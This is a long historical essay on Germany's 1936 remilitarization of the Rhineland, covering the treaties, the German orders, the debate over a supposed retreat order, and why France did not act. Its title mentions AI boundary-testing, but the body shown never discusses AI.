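# The 1936 Rhineland Remilitarization as a Bluff, and What It Suggests About AI Boundary-Testing

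## What happened in the Rhineland in March 1936?

On 7 March 1936, Adolf Hitler sent about 30,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, a region of western Germany where two treaties forbade him to keep any. France had the stronger army but did not resist, and the troops stayed. Giro's *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes* (2005), a German doctoral thesis on the French side of the crisis, reports that most historians see that day as the Western powers' last chance to stop Hitler, while a smaller group holds that the chance had already gone. Many accounts also call the move a bluff. The U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955) is typical in describing it as a gamble that France was strong enough to defeat but did not challenge.

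### The zone and the treaties

The demilitarized zone consisted of all German land west of the Rhine and a 50-kilometre-wide strip on the east bank. According to Giro, it covered more than 55,000 square kilometres and held 14.2 million people, nearly a quarter of the German population.

The demilitarized zone began as a compromise among the victors of the First World War. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch wanted the Rhine as a military frontier, and doubted that France could hold the river unless the Allies detached the Rhineland from Germany. President Woodrow Wilson thought this would violate the inhabitants' right to self-determination, and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared a second Alsace-Lorraine. So the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 left the Rhineland in Germany but barred German soldiers from it. Britain and the United States also promised to defend France against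 an unprovoked German attack. According to the annotated treaty text from the State Department's Office of the Historian, *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*, the U.S. Senate never considered the American promise, so the British one never took effect.

With no garrisons or forts in the zone, western Germany lay open to a French army. The zone also protected France, since a German attack would have to start from further back. Parker (2011), in *The First Capitulation*, estimates that remilitarization brought the areas where Germany could assemble such an attack about a hundred miles closer. The zone protected France's allies on Germany's other side too, chiefly Poland and Czechoslovakia. Léon Noël, the French ambassador in Warsaw in 1936, told a parliamentary inquiry after the war that France could keep its promises to these countries only while its army was able to cross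 the frontier, occupy the Rhineland and threaten Germany at the centre. But from 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along its eastern border, and its generals prepared to fight from behind it. Giro observes that this fitted badly with a duty to attack on Poland's behalf.

Three articles of the Versailles treaty governed the demilitarized Rhineland. Article 42 banned fortifications, and Article 43 banned armed forces, "either permanently or temporarily", along with manoeuvres and permanent works for mobilization. Article 44 classed a violation "in any manner whatever" as a hostile act against the powers that had signed. In the early years the Allies took these terms seriously. When German troops entered the zone in April 1920 to put down a communist revolt, France occupied five German towns for five weeks. In 1924 the Allied ambassadors' conference ruled that even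 army musicians broke Article 43, and in 1929 Germany agreed to cut some railway lines to a single track and to shorten or remove 13 ramps. The last Allied occupation troops left in June 1930, ahead of schedule.

The Locarno Treaty of October 1925 gave the zone a second legal basis. Germany signed it voluntarily, unlike the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had dictated. The prosecution stressed this difference at the Nuremberg trial, according to the transcript on the history website PHDN. Under the Locarno text, which the Office of the Historian publishes as *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, all five countries guaranteed Germany's western frontiers and Articles 42 and 43 of Versailles. Germany and France also agreed not to go to war with each other, with a few exceptions.

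Article 4 of Locarno set out what would happen after a breach. Normally the injured country had to go to the Council of the League of Nations, and if the Council confirmed the breach, the other signatories had to help the injured country. For a "flagrant" breach they had to help at once, without waiting for the Council, provided that the breach amounted to unprovoked aggression and that the assembly of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary. France's own right to use force in self-defence depended on the same conditions. A few battalions marching to barracks inside their own country plainly broke Article 43, but whether they were committing aggression was much more debatable.

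No signatory could leave the Locarno treaty on its own. Only the League Council could end it, by a two-thirds vote that took effect a year later. The treaty's guarantee did not cover Germany's eastern borders. British government historians note in *What's the context* (2015) that France signed separate treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia to fill that gap.

### From the decision to the march

Hitler had first thought of acting in the spring of 1937, according to notes by Ulrich von Hassell, his ambassador in Rome. In February 1936 he brought the date forward. Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, follows Hitler's adjutant Friedrich Hossbach in dating the decision to 12 February; Giro repeats a story that Hitler told his war minister, Werner von Blomberg, a week earlier at the Winter Olympics. On 14 February, Hitler called Hassell to Munich. Hitler thought Britain was militarily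 weak and busy elsewhere and France was divided at home, and he expected economic sanctions at worst. Italy, the other guarantor of Locarno, had fallen out with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia. On 22 February its dictator, Benito Mussolini, confirmed to Hassell that Italy would stand aside if Britain and France responded to a German move.

Germany publicly justified the remilitarization by citing the treaty of mutual assistance that France and the Soviet Union had signed on 2 May 1935. Germany complained that month that the pact was incompatible with Locarno. Britain, Italy and Belgium replied that it was compatible, and Germany recorded its disagreement and let the matter rest until the French parliament took up ratification in February 1936. Hassell's notes make the grievance hard to believe, because they show that Hitler refused to use warnings in Paris and London to prevent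 ratification. He wanted it as a "platform" for his own move. The Nuremberg prosecutors produced a German military plan dated the day the pact was signed, which they read as a plan for the Rhineland. Its details did not match the 1936 operation, so Hassell's notes are the better evidence.

The French Chamber of Deputies approved the pact on 27 February by 353 votes to 164. On 2 March Hitler assured the French ambassador, André François-Poncet, that detailed proposals for better relations were on their way. The same day Blomberg issued the order for the march. Under the order, as quoted in the trial transcript at PHDN (1945), Germany's Locarno obligations towards the zone were "to be regarded as obsolete", and units of the army and air force were to go to garrisons there in a "surprise move". Historians disagree about what the troops were to do if the French attacked. Several of Hitler's advisers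 thought the risk too high. According to Hossbach, Hitler nearly called the operation off on 5 March because he feared that Paris and London had found out.

Hitler went ahead on Saturday 7 March, when British ministers would be away for the weekend. He had also reintroduced conscription on a Saturday, a year earlier. At ten in the morning the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, began informing the ambassadors of the other Locarno powers, and at noon Hitler addressed the Reichstag, the German parliament. Some detachments had been moving since dawn. The French consul general reported that soldiers at Cologne waited on the east bank of the Rhine until Hitler announced in his speech that they were crossing. The German government had flown in journalists to watch, after telling them they were going to a ship launch in Hamburg.

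### How many soldiers

The force consisted of 19 infantry battalions and 13 artillery detachments, with some aircraft and anti-aircraft guns. Three of the battalions, each of at most 800 men, went on to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, close to the western border. About 30,000 Landespolizei, state police with military training and equipment, were already in the zone. The French military attaché in Berlin warned his government to count them. The German army absorbed them at once.

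Three battalions went on towards the frontier. According to several accounts, including the U.S. Naval Institute's, these were the only battalions that crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. That cannot be true, because the new garrisons included Cologne, Mainz and Koblenz, which are all on the west bank.

Published totals for the German force range from 30,000 to 100,000, mostly because they count different things. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's bibliography *Reoccupation of Rhineland, 7 Mar 1936* (2012) lists several of them together.

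| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Regular troops: the 19 battalions and the artillery | Benoist-Méchin, in the U.S. Army Military History Institute list |
| About 35,000 | Regular troops in the zone by 9 March | U.S. Naval Institute |
| About 35,000 | Regular troops and armed police together | Watt |
| About 65,000 | 35,000 regulars and some 30,000 police | Haines and Hoffman, in the U.S. Army Military History Institute list |
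| About 100,000 | Strength some weeks later, with police, Labour Corps, SS and other paramilitaries | U.S. Naval Institute |

Watt's figure of 35,000 is an outlier. If 30,000 of those men were police, only 5,000 were regulars, far too few for 19 battalions. The rest of the evidence best fits roughly 30,000 regulars joining roughly 30,000 police. French intelligence estimated a much higher number at the time.

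### The peace offers and the League

Hitler told the Reichstag that the Soviet pact had emptied Locarno of meaning and that Germany no longer considered itself bound. He added, in Hitler (1936), *Extracts from a speech to the Reichstag*, "We have no territorial claims to make in Europe." With the announcement came seven proposals. The main ones were:

- a new demilitarized zone on both sides of the border with France and Belgium;
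- a 25-year non-aggression pact with those two countries, which Britain and Italy would guarantee;
- an agreement against surprise air attack;
- non-aggression pacts with Germany's eastern neighbours;
- a German return to the League, which Hitler had left in 1933.

These offers required Germany to give up little. A demilitarized zone of any depth on the French side would have included the Maginot Line. A Soviet speaker, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *German Denunciation of the Treaty of Locarno*, pointed out that the treaty Hitler had just renounced was already a non-aggression pact with the same guarantors. It had no time limit, and it also covered the demilitarized zone. Many people in Britain nevertheless welcomed the proposals, and the government wanted to negotiate on them.

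France and Belgium appealed to the League on 8 March. The Council met in London from 14 March. On 19 March it found that Germany had broken Article 43, in a vote that was unanimous except for the countries directly involved, whose votes were not counted. Nobody acted on the finding. The other four Locarno powers did not claim that the conditions for immediate help existed, and as a group they never directly asked Germany to withdraw its troops. They proposed instead that Germany suspend further activity in the zone, that an international force occupy a strip along the border, and that the international court rule on the Soviet pact. Germany rejected the plan on 24 March.

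Five days later Hitler held an election on his policy. The ballot had no space for a "no", and he officially won 98.8 per cent. In May the British government asked Germany whether it now felt able to sign a treaty and keep it. Germany never answered. The League Council postponed the question from session to session until 1939, when it stopped meeting. According to the Office of the Historian, Germany kept the Rhineland "without making any concessions".

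### Bluff, fait accompli, resolve and private information

Four terms help in working out what kind of move this was.

A *bluff* is an act meant to make an opponent expect a fight that the actor could not sustain or would not accept. A bluff can be about strength, where the actor pretends to have forces that do not exist, or about willingness, where the forces may be real but the actor intends to back down if challenged.

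In public, Germany did little to exaggerate the strength of the force it sent. Its announcement on 7 March, carried by New Zealand newspapers (Papers Past, *German Moves Troops*), gave the same figures historians give now, 19 battalions and 13 artillery detachments. The announcement left out the Landespolizei, so if anything it understated the force. German diplomats also called the move "symbolic". If there was a bluff, it was mainly about whether Germany would fight. Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany would "succumb rather than capitulate". A few days later the war minister's guidance to newspapers, which Giro quotes, encouraged them to mention how small the force was without letting the enemy conclude that Germany had "cold feet".

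On 8 March, unofficial circles in Moscow were already calling the march a bluff, by which they meant an attempt to scare France out of ratifying its pact with the Soviet Union. In that sense it failed, because the French Senate approved the pact four days later by 231 votes to 52.

A *fait accompli* means taking something first, so that the other side must either accept the change or use force to reverse it. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, complained that Germany was asking France to accept one. Once German soldiers had crossed the line on 7 March, French soldiers would have had to move into German towns, and perhaps fire first, to reverse the change. A fait accompli can work without any bluff, because the defender may know what the other side would do and still decide that the change is not worth a war.

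*Resolve* is how much a side will suffer rather than give way. It is separate from strength, since a country with the better army may care less about the dispute or fear war more.

*Private information* is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other cannot see. French agents could try to count German battalions, but they could not observe whether Hitler would order those battalions to stand and fight. Hitler also had to infer French and British resolve, which he did from their quarrels and from Britain's weak conduct over Ethiopia. His nerves on 5 March suggest that he did not fully trust the inference. Blomberg's top-secret order of 2 March was the most useful kind of private information because it included instructions for what the troops should do if the French came.

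## Were the German troops ordered to withdraw if France resisted?

German troops were almost certainly not ordered to withdraw if France resisted, at least not in the sense that popular accounts mean. Under the surviving orders, they were to resist a French attack, and those nearest the border could fall back to a defensive line on and around the Rhine, but they were not to leave the demilitarized zone. It is harder to establish what Hitler would have done once fighting began.

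Accounts of a secret retreat order differ on what would have triggered it. According to EBSCO's reference article *German Troops March into the Rhineland*, Blomberg ordered the troops to retire immediately if the French advanced across the border. Langworth, in *Churchill and the Rhineland*, writes that they were to "turn back and not to resist" if the French army challenged them. In History Learning's *Rhineland 1936*, the generals were to order a retreat at any sign that France would respond with force. This last version cannot be right, because the German garrisons stayed where they were even though the generals knew that France had moved divisions up to its eastern border.

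The other versions are harder to dismiss, because no French soldier crossed the border, so nobody saw how the Germans would react. The evidence consists of what German commanders wrote beforehand, what they did during the following week, and what Germans said about it years later. These sources conflict, and the later accounts support the retreat story most strongly.

### The orders of 2 and 3 March

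Blomberg's top-secret order of 2 March deserves the most weight because it went to the heads of the army, navy and air force, whom he had no reason to bluff. The original German text is in *NT Vol XXXIV*, a volume of documents from the Nuremberg trial. Its eight numbered points are mostly about timing and secrecy, and none mentions withdrawal. The seventh covers two possible foreign reactions. If the other Locarno powers responded with military preparations, Blomberg alone would decide on any countermeasure. If enemy forces violated the border "with offensive intent", the troops were to follow their deployment and combat instructions.

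In a 1966 article, Watt examined the German military papers, including the orders that Blomberg and the army's commander-in-chief, Werner von Fritsch, issued on 2 and 3 March. If the enemy attacked across the border, the troops were to hold the occupied zone and stop the advance. If the French threatened to force their way over the Rhine, the troops were to fall back to a line formed by the river Roer, the Rhine and the Black Forest, and to remove the bridges and anything else that could help an army cross.

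The three battalions at Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken would have met the French first. The historian James Emmerson found that they had instructions not to flee, and to take up prepared positions and hold them for as long as possible. Wilhelm Deist, who wrote on rearmament in the German official history of the war, adds that they were to fight alongside a reinforced border guard and use barriers prepared in advance. Further back, the army concentrated stronger units between Frankfurt, Koblenz and Karlsruhe to prevent a French force from joining a Czechoslovak one on the river Main.

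Some smaller provisions in Blomberg's order also fit a defence of the river. He sent one fighter wing to the Cologne area and another to the Koblenz area, and placed anti-aircraft guns in or near the towns with the most important Rhine crossings. Germany had also copied from France a system of "stages of tension", which raised readiness step by step before open mobilization. Blomberg asked his commanders which first-stage measures they would want if neighbouring states began military preparations, so he was considering making his forces readier to fight if France prepared.

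Other provisions made the force less ready for battle. To keep the move looking peaceful, Blomberg forbade any protective or advance measures without his express order and did not recall soldiers from leave. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the German command also kept a strip about eight miles deep along the French and Belgian borders clear of troops, though it cannot have been completely clear, since Aachen and Saarbrücken both lie within eight miles of a border. These were precautions against provoking France, and we cannot infer from them what the troops would have done under attack.

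### A retreat to the Rhine

The retreat story probably arose partly because people confused falling back to a defensive line with leaving the Rhineland. Holding the planned line meant giving up some ground. Aachen lies west of the Roer, and Trier and Saarbrücken lie well west of the Rhine, so the French could have taken all three towns. In the south, where the Rhine forms the border, the line ran along the hills behind the river.

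Even so, the Germans would have kept much of the demilitarized zone. Nearly all of the 50-kilometre strip on the east bank lay behind the line, as did Cologne, on the west bank of the Rhine but east of the Roer. To restore the zone, a French army would have had to fight past the forward battalions and then cross the Rhine without bridges. If the Germans had left entirely, as the popular story has it, the zone would have been demilitarized again without a battle. The American historian Gerhard Weinberg therefore calls the retreat provision a "tactical defensive move". He finds no plan for the troops to return to their old positions outside the zone.

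Historians disagree about how much of the west bank the Germans meant to keep. Some accounts have "Ruhr" instead of "Roer", probably by mistake. The Ruhr joins the Rhine from the east, so a line along it would have been much further back. The British historian Norman Gibbs also thought that the troops on the west bank would withdraw across the Rhine and concentrate at the bridgeheads on the east bank. If Gibbs is right, France could have taken the whole west bank with fairly little fighting. That would have been a serious German defeat, but German soldiers would still have been in the zone and at war with France.

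Plans to hold the river line predated Hitler's rule. In the winter of 1931–32, junior offices in the army's disguised general staff planned to arm police and Nazi stormtroopers with army weapons. These men were to hold at least the strip on the east bank if the French tried to reoccupy the zone. On 25 October 1933, just after Germany left the League, Blomberg issued a directive on how to respond if other countries imposed sanctions by force. He wrote that the government would meet any hostile advance with local armed resistance "regardless of the prospects of military success".

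This directive is the strongest written statement that Germany would fight a hopeless battle rather than give way. But its value as evidence is limited, because it was written two and a half years before the march and Blomberg's covering letter forbade all practical preparations for the time being, partly because their discovery would have revealed that Germany was breaching its obligations in the zone. The directive therefore shows what the government intended in 1933, when it had hardly any means of carrying that out.

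In the May 1935 plan code-named *Schulung* ("training"), which the Nuremberg prosecutors linked to the Rhineland, Blomberg asked the three services to assume pure defence in the west and, if necessary, "delaying resistance", which means giving ground slowly to delay the attacker. The document volume's editors think the plan may have been meant for a clash with Italy in the Tyrol. Even if it was, Blomberg was already thinking of the west as a place where a weak force would give up ground to gain time, and the orders of March 1936 followed the same idea.

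### Where the story comes from

Most of the evidence for a retreat order dates from after the event, and much of it from after 1945.

Hitler himself is the most quoted source. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, reported in his memoirs that Hitler later admitted he would have had to pull back if the French had marched. History Learning gives the familiar English version, in which the Germans would have withdrawn "with our tails between our legs", but cites no source. Kurt von Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor, recorded a similar remark from their meeting at Berchtesgaden on 12 February 1938. Hitler said he had risked a great deal in 1936 with a handful of battalions, and that a French advance would have forced the Germans to withdraw.

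At Berchtesgaden, Hitler had a clear motive to exaggerate Germany's weakness in 1936. He was pressing Schuschnigg to accept his demands on Austria, and wanted him to believe that France and Britain would not help. His argument was that if they had not dared to act when Germany was weak, they would hardly do so now that it was stronger. Max Domarus, who edited Hitler's speeches, gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that Hitler regularly called one decision or another the hardest or most daring of his life for rhetorical effect. Domarus thinks Hitler was much less worried on 7 March 1936 than after leaving the League of Nations in 1933, because by 1936 he had seen so many examples of French weakness.

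Even taken at face value, Hitler's remarks do not describe an order. "We would have had to withdraw" is a judgement about what superior French strength would have forced on Germany. A commander could say this about troops who had instructions to fight and would have lost. The tank general Heinz Guderian also said after the war that German resistance would have collapsed, which implies that the troops did not have orders not to resist.

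The next most famous source is Alfred Jodl's testimony at Nuremberg in June 1946. Jodl had run the National Defence Department in Blomberg's ministry. He told the court that the generals had "the uneasy feeling of a gambler whose entire fortune is at stake", and that the French covering army alone could have blown the German forces to pieces. He was on trial for planning aggressive war, and evidence that the army had been weak made the charge less plausible. His lawyer, Franz Exner, used the testimony in this way. *NO GUILT FELT*, a newspaper report of July 1946, describes Exner telling the court that the generals had seen themselves as gamblers over the Rhineland and that their attitude throughout was defensive. Wilhelm Keitel, another defendant, made a similar remark about French strength. Maurice Gamelin, the French army's chief of staff in 1936, later suspected that Keitel only wanted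 to make the French military look ridiculous.

It is more informative that Jodl did not mention an order to retreat when Exner questioned him about the reoccupation. He was well placed to know of one, since Blomberg's order directed the army and air force to report on the progress of the move to Jodl's own department. Such an order would also have helped his defence. He did describe a proposal to pull back the three forward battalions if France withdrew four or five times as many men from its side of the border, but Hitler turned it down. Hitler also rejected, "very bluntly", a suggestion from Ludwig Beck, the chief of the general staff, that Germany should promise not to fortify the land west of the Rhine.

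Two officers came closer to describing a retreat order. Hossbach, Hitler's adjutant, wrote in his memoirs that the plan was to withdraw the troops behind the Rhine if France attacked. Bernhard von Lossberg, a staff officer who became a general, wrote in 1949 that the battalions near the border had orders to give way quickly if the French marched in. The German verb he used, *ausweichen*, is the ordinary military word for avoiding contact with a stronger enemy, and it does not specify where the troops would stop. Both accounts are compatible with a retreat to the Rhine. Lossberg's "quickly" is hard to reconcile with Emmerson's finding that the battalions were to hold on for as long as they could. The 1936 instructions are better evidence on that point than Lossberg's memory of them in 1949. Former officers also had a reason to stress caution after Germany's defeat, because it let them present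 the army as prudent and Hitler as reckless.

### Nerves in Berlin

Accounts of panic in Berlin have also encouraged belief in the retreat story. Some of the panic was real, but the most dramatic reports have the weakest sources.

Hossbach was present when Hitler wavered on 5 March. According to him, Hitler asked how late he could still stop the troops. Watt adds that Hitler had a violent scene the same day with Joachim von Ribbentrop, his foreign affairs adviser. The next day Hitler told his ministers to keep their nerve and predicted nothing worse than paper protests.

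Accounts from the days just after the march differ on how worried the German leaders were. On the evening of 8 March the French prime minister, Albert Sarraut, gave a defiant radio address. François-Poncet reported from Berlin the next day that it seemed to have surprised and worried the German leaders. He based this on Monday's newspapers, which had left the address out or printed only short summaries. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, noted in a diary entry probably written on 8 March that France was going to the League, and concluded, "So it will not act." He added that Hitler was immensely happy. Goebbels admired Hitler and was not a neutral witness, but he saw him that day and wrote at once.

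The accounts in memoirs are more dramatic. Hans Bernd Gisevius, a civil servant who later joined the resistance, claimed that Hitler had a nervous breakdown on 7 March and, weeping, nearly recalled the troops. The diplomat Erich Kordt, another opponent of the regime, wrote that Hitler was close to a breakdown and for a time thought he had lost. Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, then military attaché in London, described Hitler raging and apparently wanting to withdraw, until the foreign minister, Neurath, calmly told him that they were in now and would stay in. Geyr admitted that he knew this only from hearsay. Geneviève Tabouis, a well-connected French journalist, wrote in 1938 that Hitler had threatened to kill himself if France responded, but she gave no evidence and got the year of the remilitarization wrong.

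The evidence that Blomberg lost his nerve is much stronger. Some days after the march, the German service attachés in London telegraphed that war and peace were about equally likely. Watt dates the telegram to around 13 March, when the Locarno powers were meeting in London. Blomberg wanted to withdraw the garrisons of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, but Hitler ignored him. On 14 March Hitler told a crowd in Munich that he was following his path "with the assurance of a sleepwalker", and he later spoke of his war minister's weak nerves.

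Blomberg's own order left the decision on military countermeasures to him, and he wanted to give up the forward towns before any French soldier had crossed the border. A French advance might well have made him want to give up more. But he could not do it alone, and Hitler overruled him, as he overruled Jodl's superiors and Beck, choosing the riskier course each time. These refusals are better evidence of Hitler's attitude than the stories of weeping, but he made them while France was taking no military action, so they cannot prove that he would have held firm against an invasion.

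Fritsch's words to the French have the same weakness. François-Poncet reported on 12 March that the general had expressed surprise that France had massed ten divisions on its eastern border against three German divisions in the Rhineland. Fritsch also said that war would be unavoidable if the French entered German territory. This agrees with his orders of 3 March, but any general would say the same to deter an attack, and by the time he spoke it was fairly clear that none was coming.

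### How historians changed their minds

Watt's 1956 article stated as fact that "on French action" the troops "were to withdraw again". Ten years later, having seen the German orders, he rejected that claim. Weinberg and Emmerson reached the same conclusion. Deist wrote that the idea that the three battalions would have withdrawn without a fight belonged to the "realm of legends".

Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, goes further and rejects as legends both the claim that the German armed forces were ordered to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted strongly and the claim that Hitler acted against the will of his generals. According to Lemay, the generals had wanted the move since the end of 1933. This seems hard to reconcile with Blomberg's behaviour in March, but the generals could have wanted soldiers back in the Rhineland and still thought that the spring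 of 1936 was too early. If Lemay is right about what they wanted, the memoirs and the Nuremberg testimony, which portray reluctant officers swept along by Hitler, call for even more caution.

Giro agrees that it is hard to imagine the troops withdrawing from the entire zone without serious resistance. He thinks it more likely that the forward battalions, helped by the Landespolizei, would have fought a delaying retreat to the Rhine, and that the army would then have defended the east bank. But he does not think the orders prove what Hitler would have chosen. Hitler could have changed them at any time, and two days before the march he had asked how late he could still stop it.

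Despite this work, the older version still appears in reference articles and on popular websites, perhaps partly because it comes with a quotation from Hitler. The orders that contradict it are in German, in a volume of trial documents, and the decisive clause refers the reader to another set of instructions.

### In what sense it was a bluff

The march was a bluff in the sense that Germany could not have sustained the war it was risking. There is strong evidence for this. The men in charge of the army thought they would lose a war with France. Jodl had reasons to exaggerate at Nuremberg, but Blomberg, the war minister, had none in March 1936, when he wanted to abandon three towns because of a telegram. When Hitler promised the Reichstag that Germany would not give way, he was threatening a war that Blomberg was desperate to avoid.

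The evidence that Germany would have refused to fight at all is poor. No known order required the troops to leave the zone, and the surviving orders provided for a fight. If France had resisted, the most likely result would therefore have been a small battle near the border, followed by a German retreat to the Rhine. Hitler would then have had to choose between defending the river and giving up the zone, and on 7 March he quite possibly did not know which he would do.

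If the Germans had secret orders to withdraw without fighting, France could have recovered the zone with a show of force, and its failure to try looks like falling for a bluff. Under the actual orders, French ministers were right to expect that the Germans would shoot. They had to reckon with casualties on the first day and perhaps a contested river crossing after that. Whether they were also right about the number of German troops and how well armed they were is a separate question.

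## Why did France not act, and did it overestimate German strength?

France overestimated the German force in the Rhineland, but this was probably not why it did not act. The French generals counted the German soldiers and armed police roughly correctly, but reached alarming totals by adding more than 200,000 members of Nazi organizations who could not have resisted a regular army. The prime minister, Albert Sarraut, thought the real force was small and still did not send troops against it. His generals insisted on mobilizing first, an election was seven weeks away, and Britain was pressing France not to act alone.

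German History in Documents and Images gives the usual explanation, that France overestimated the German troops and did not want to act without British support. The lack of British support mattered much more than the overestimate.

### How 60,000 men became 265,000

Watt traces the 265,000 figure to French intelligence reports that included the members of every Nazi party organization in the Rhineland. Giro gives a French general staff count, itemized by group, that totals 295,000. The totals differ by 30,000, and four of the listed groups have 30,000 members each, so 265,000 is probably the same count with one of those groups missing.

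| Group | French count | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | 30,000 | The soldiers who marched in |
| Landespolizei | 30,000 | Armed state police with military training |
| Labour Corps | 30,000 | Men on state building work, who drilled with spades |
| SA | 150,000 | Nazi stormtroopers, without weapons |
| SS | 25,000 | The party's political elite, few of them armed |
| NSKK | 30,000 | Civilians who drove the SA and SS in their own vehicles |

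Most of these descriptions come from Dobler, the French consul general in Cologne, who testified to the parliamentary inquiry after the war. He said he would never have dreamed of counting anyone but the army and the Landespolizei. The SS of 1936 went on one night march a week and practised with wooden hand grenades. Dobler had watched the Labour Corps closely and thought its men could quickly become excellent infantry. The Labour Corps would have built tank obstacles if the French had come, but it had no weapons, artillery or officers. The French general staff also counted about 15,000 policemen twice, because the German army had listed them as its own troops since 1935.

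Dobler put the soldiers and police together at 53,000 to 54,000 men, and Gamelin, the army's chief of staff, put them at 60,000. The two men nearly agreed on the size of the force that could fight, and Gamelin's number is close to the one that best fits the evidence today. The overestimate came from treating the other 235,000 men as troops.

French generals had counted in this way for years. In December 1933, according to Papers Past's *Military Strength*, General Debeney of the Supreme Council of War estimated that Germany had 2.7 million men available. Only 140,000 were in the regular army. A million were stormtroopers, and another 1.3 million were men under forty who had fought in the world war. *The French Army in 1936* (2018), a reprinted article by a French general, credits Germany with 480,000 soldiers at the end of 1935 and adds 550,000 "other regular forces", meaning the Landespolizei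 and the SS.

A similar count, of more than 200,000, reached London within a week of the march. It included 150,000 stormtroopers and up to 10,000 members of the Austrian Legion. The *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent, whose report appears in Papers Past's *Strong Forces*, called the count "more accurate" than what ministers had before. Some intelligence was much better. According to the U.S. Army Military History Institute, the journalist William Shirer mentions an Allied estimate of 35,000 men, or three divisions, for 7 March itself.

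### Did the generals believe it?

The generals may have believed the worst because they knew so little about German arms production. According to Giro, French intelligence was fairly well informed about the number of German soldiers and knew that Germany lacked experienced officers. But the Germans kept their arms production secret, and French intelligence tended to assume the worst. On 31 March the war minister, General Louis Maurin, told the Belgian ambassador that Germany was spending 100 billion francs a year on arms and France two billion, though he admitted that his information was very imprecise. The economic historian Alfred Sauvy later put German spending at about 14.6 billion and French at 10.4 billion.

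The generals also had reasons to prefer high estimates of German strength. French intelligence credited Germany with 24 infantry divisions, three armoured divisions, two cavalry divisions and an alpine brigade, totalling over 500,000 men. The armoured divisions actually had little more than armoured cars. The historian Peter Jackson calls the estimate an absurd exaggeration, meant to frighten politicians and the public into paying for French rearmament. By January 1936 deputies were repeating the exaggeration in parliament. One declared that the German army was already twice as strong as the French, and the deputy responsible for reporting on the war budget confirmed it.

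Sarraut told the inquiry that the generals did not want to fight, and that they made "gigantic" proposals because they knew he would have to refuse. This accusation suited him because it shifted the blame from his government to the army. But the general staff's list gives it some support, since whoever drew up the list could see that half of the men on it were stormtroopers.

Still, the generals seem to have truly feared a war, and one that would spread well beyond the Rhineland. General Pujo, the air force's chief of staff, expected 400 German aircraft to bomb Paris and Lyon if France moved, although the French air force was still well ahead in aircraft and trained men. Maurin was waiting for a report on whether French anti-aircraft guns could hit the faster German planes, and until it came he assumed they could not. Most likely, the generals sincerely did not want to risk a war and did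 not look hard at numbers that supported their caution.

### Did Germany cause the overestimate?

According to the U.S. Army Military History Institute's summary, the historian Robert O'Neill took the figure of 265,000 as a sign that Hitler's deception had succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with German officials' efforts that week to make the force look small. The German Embassy in London announced that it numbered only 36,500 men, including police, with no armoured units or bombers. If there were about 30,000 soldiers and about 30,000 police, the embassy understated the force by more than 20,000. Watt's total of about 35,000 soldiers and police is so close to the embassy's figure that it may come from the same statement.

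The German press had similar orders. On 7 March the propaganda ministry told newspapers not to make their reports from the Rhine "martial" and to leave out scenes of people singing about beating France. The war ministry's guidance a few days later, which warned against suggesting "cold feet", included a model sentence in which French troops of every kind faced one harmless infantry battalion in Saarbrücken that was busy training recruits. The ministry chose the newspapers carefully and told them to rewrite the material so that nobody would notice its source.

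German deception contributed to the general impression of German strength. After bringing back conscription in March 1935, Germany tended to exaggerate the size of its army to impress other countries, and constant parades of uniformed party members made it hard for foreigners to judge who could fight. The propaganda ministry also banned newspapers from listing the units that had entered the zone, which made the official figures harder to check. But the French general staff decided on its own to count drivers and men with spades as soldiers, contrary to the German government's public statements.

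### The meetings of 7 to 10 March

The march surprised French military intelligence. In a note on 7 March, the army staff passed on one report that the Germans would come on 12 or 15 March, another that they would come on 1 April, and a third, from a Paris newspaper, that they had arrived that morning.

The men who met over the next four days gave very different accounts of their discussions afterwards, each making himself look firmer than the others. Sakwa (1973), in *The Franco-Polish Alliance and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland*, calls the accounts of Gamelin and the foreign minister, Flandin, "exercises in buck-passing". Documents from that week are therefore more reliable than the memoirs.

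According to Watt, a group of ministers met the service chiefs at 10 a.m. on 7 March. Georges Mandel, the minister of posts, wanted immediate mobilization, but the chiefs discouraged him. At 6 p.m. the air force and the navy said they could do nothing without general mobilization. Gamelin said the couverture, the partial mobilization that manned the frontier, was possible. The ministers decided only to recall soldiers from leave and man the Maginot Line. That evening the British ambassador reported to London that Flandin had promised France would not act alone.

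The full cabinet met the next morning. The best-known account comes from the journalist Pierre Lazareff, who heard it from Sarraut, Flandin and Maurin. Mandel again argued for force, warning that Hitler would try anything if this went unpunished. Sarraut and a few others agreed at first. Someone asked Maurin what it would take to send a few divisions into the Rhineland quickly. Maurin answered that the army could not move at all without general mobilization, and that Gamelin had confirmed this. Jacques Stern, the minister for the colonies, said he could not understand why the army had not told the cabinet earlier. Marcel Déat, the air minister, predicted that parliament would throw out any government that mobilized so soon before an election. The cabinet decided to go to the League of Nations. Déat later wrote that by the end nobody was asking for military action.

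Flandin telegraphed the League at 6.15 that evening, before Sarraut promised on the radio that France would not leave Strasbourg under German guns. France then had 54,600 men in position along the German border. According to Papers Past's *Rhine Defences*, the War Ministry stressed to reporters that the troops on the Maginot Line were not at war strength and that no soldiers had come from other parts of France.

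The service chiefs met at Gamelin's office on the evening of 8 March. Admiral Durand-Viel, head of the navy, said the government wanted to know whether the army was ready to drive the Germans out. Gamelin replied that this would mean war, which would require general mobilization. The chiefs then discussed how to defend France against a German attack, though there was no sign of one. They agreed to stop leave in the east, watch the skies from Belfort to the sea, and raise fuel reserves. They planned no operation to recover the zone.

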